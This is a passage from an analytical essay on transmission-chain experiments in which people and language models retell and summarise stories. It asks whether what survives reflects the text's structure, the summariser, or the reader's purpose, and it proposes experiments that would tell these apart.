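Despite these changes, ratings of how happy or sad the stories were barely changed across the retellings, whether people or ChatGPT retold them. This is some of the best evidence here for the view that structure belongs to the text. The writer had put the emotion throughout the story, and two very different kinds of reteller preserved it without being told to.

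Other explanations remain. ChatGPT was trained on stories written by people, so it may have learned what people usually keep. After its first retelling, it also repeated most of the concepts, which would preserve the emotion even if it gave the emotion no special weight. A supporter of the third view could add that the retellers agreed because they assumed the same purpose, since conveying a feeling is an ordinary reason to tell a story.

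#### Biases that models share with people

*Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) reports five experiments on ChatGPT that used material from earlier studies of people. Like the people in those studies, ChatGPT was more likely to preserve information that was negative, social, threatening or consistent with gender stereotypes. It also favoured content that breaks biological expectations.

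These results seem to conflict with the stable emotions in the other study, since a chain that keeps more negative information should make stories sadder. Breithaupt and colleagues point out that Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which parts of the original survived, while their own raters judged the whole text, including anything new. A chain could keep more of the bad news and still sound as happy as before if the retellers added cheerful details, which a count of surviving parts would leave out.

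The agreement between ChatGPT and people does not show that threats are central to the stories. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on cultural transmission, attributes the agreement to the human writing on which such models train. If that is right, the model's summaries are weak independent evidence, because it learned from people. It is also unclear what it learned. Threats may be common in its training data, which would raise the summary prior for sentences about threats, or the model may have learned to treat leaving out a threat as a serious mistake.

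Whether a model should favour threatening information also depends on the reader's purpose. In an interview about the study in PsyPost's *OpenAI's ChatGPT exhibits a surprisingly human-like transmission chain bias* (2023), one of the researchers said that a model giving advice on climbing should emphasise a forecast of storms, whereas a model summarising the news should not exaggerate threats.

#### How much each sentence of a summary covers

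Other research looks for regularities in the amount of compression. Zhong, Can and colleagues, in *Coarse-graining, scale invariance, and emergence of summarization in narratives*, model a story as a hierarchy of key points, each of which stands for several smaller ones. For long stories, the model predicts that the share of the story a key point covers follows a fixed distribution. In data from a study of human memory, recall matched this prediction more closely for longer stories.

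This suggests that summaries have a structure that does not depend on the story or the person. To that extent it supports the second view, but the result concerns how much of the story each recalled sentence covers, not which events it describes. Two people could match the predicted distribution while recalling different events. The hierarchy may also come from how human memory organises any meaningful material, which would make it a property of the summariser. Zhong and colleagues analysed recall of the original story, so their result does not show what would happen in a chain.

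### Three sources of agreement

Different models may keep the same content for at least three reasons. The text may have a structure that any competent summariser would follow. The models may have learned from much the same data. Or their developers may have adjusted them with ratings from people who liked similar answers. The study by Trienes and colleagues found no consistent differences between model families, which fits all three explanations.

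Comparisons of newer models face the same difficulty. *Meaning and Word Overlap in AI Summaries*, a student paper by Mhaiskar (2025), compares single summaries that ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 wrote of 100 CNN articles. The average similarity scores are almost equal, at 0.586, 0.595 and 0.590, and Mhaiskar concludes that the models select much the same information. But the paper gives one score for each model, not one for each pair of models. If the scores compare each summary with its article, they show only that the models stayed about equally close to the articles, and the models may have kept different facts.

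Mhaiskar also reports higher scores for articles with a single clear point than for articles with several. Supporters of the second view would expect that pattern if the scores measure agreement between models. The pattern would not rule out shared training, because three models with the same habits would also agree more often on an article with one obvious subject.

The models' agreement on toxicity went against the content of the starting texts, so the texts can't explain it. The base models already showed the same agreement, so preference training is an unlikely source. Most cases are harder to explain, because a fact that the text emphasises is usually also one that training data and human raters would favour. To separate the explanations, an experimenter needs cases where they predict different results.

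### Experiments that would separate the views

Three designs would do this. The table gives a simple version of what each view predicts.

| Design | The measure belongs to the summariser | The structure belongs to the text and the world | The reader's purpose sets the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a text around a detail that no reader would call important | Some summarisers keep the detail and others drop it | All summarisers tend to keep it | It disappears unless the reader needs it |
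| Train copies of one model to penalise different omissions | Each copy keeps what its training favoured | The copies still keep much the same content | The copies agree once they have the same instructions |
| Change the stated purpose but not the text | Each summariser's own preferences remain | A common core remains for every purpose | The content changes with the purpose |

#### An unimportant detail with a lot of structure

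An experimenter could write accident reports in which the colour of a folder, red or green, determines a trivial detail in every paragraph, such as the ink of a signature or the label on a box. A reader could then infer the colour from any paragraph, and the colour explains why the details go together, so it is close to a natural latent within the report. The cause of the accident would appear only once, in a sentence as long as those that give the trivial details.

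If several summarisers kept the folder's colour and dropped the cause, structure in the text would outweigh what most readers care about. If they all dropped the colour, a defender of natural abstractions could fairly reply that a folder's colour has no effect outside the report, while a brake failure does. But the defender would then be giving up the idea that the structure of the text alone decides what survives. The relevant structure would be the world's, and the experimenter would have to vary that instead.

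Repeating the colour in every paragraph would be a worse test, because a summariser might take the repetition as a sign that the writer considered the colour important and keep it for that reason.

*From Storytelling to Facebook* describes a related experiment with 1,080 people in 360 chains of three. It used pairs of stories that differed in only one detail, which was negative, disgusting or threatening in one version and neutral in the other. In one story, about a disease outbreak in a hospital, the disgusting version gave contaminated faeces as the likely source. The folder experiment would also keep the rest of the text constant, but it would vary how much of the text depends on an uninteresting detail, rather than how striking the detail is to people.

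#### Copies with different measures

For the second design, the experimenter could train two copies of one model on the report with two facts. One copy would learn to treat a mistake about A as three times as serious as a mistake about B, and the other would learn the reverse. The copies would share all their earlier training, so any difference between them would come from the measures.

The theory gives exact predictions for optimal summarisers at β = 1. If A and B are independent, each copy is right after five rounds about 80 percent of the time on the fact it weights more heavily and 51 percent on the other, as before. If A and B always have the same answer because the same fault causes both, the best summaries get both facts right or both wrong. Getting both wrong gives a distortion of 4 under either set of weights, so each copy makes that mistake in 1.8 percent of reports in each round.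 After five rounds, each copy is right on both facts about 92 percent of the time.

Two summarisers with opposite priorities would therefore produce the same summaries, only because of how the facts are related in the source. An experimenter could make A and B agree in 50, 75, 90 and 100 percent of reports, and see how quickly the copies' summaries became alike. If they became alike well before 100 percent, agreement between summarisers would often come from the source. If they stayed different until almost 100 percent, agreement on ordinary documents would more probably come from similar distortion measures.

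Perez and colleagues partly followed this design when they compared base and later versions of the same models. Both versions of each model shared their early training and received the same texts. Later training moved the attractor towards shorter and more difficult texts, so changing the summariser changed the outcome of the chain. But that training did not target a measure known to the experimenters, and the scores did not measure which facts survived.

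To find out how much agreement comes from shared training data, the experimenter would also need models trained on separate datasets. Small models would be enough if the reports were simple. If two models trained on unrelated datasets agreed as often as two trained on the same one, shared data could not explain their agreement.

#### The same text for different readers

The third design is the easiest to run with existing models. Each chain would start from the same accident report, but the instructions would name an insurer, a railway engineer or a local historian as the reader, or no reader at all. Researchers would run the chains with several models and use a fixed list of questions to check which facts each version kept.

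If the purpose alone determined the distortion measure, chains for the insurer would resemble each other whichever model wrote them, and would differ from chains for the historian. A fact that every model kept for every reader might reflect structure in the text, although shared training could also explain it. If only one model kept a fact, and kept it for every reader, that would show a preference in that model. The chains with no named reader would show what each model keeps by default.

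Breithaupt and colleagues cite experiments in which directing people's attention to the emotional content of a story changed what survived the retellings. The instructions in the language-model studies described above varied how freely a model could depart from the text (Perez and colleagues) or how strictly it had to preserve the details (Mohamed and colleagues), but not who the text was for.

The experimenter would also have to decide whether to repeat the purpose in every round. If only the first summariser knows that the reader is an insurer, later summarisers apply their defaults to a text that contains mostly what an insurer needs. They can drop facts about fault, but they can't recover the history of the railway line, which the first summary left out. The last version might still look like a summary for an insurer, even though the later summarisers had different priorities.
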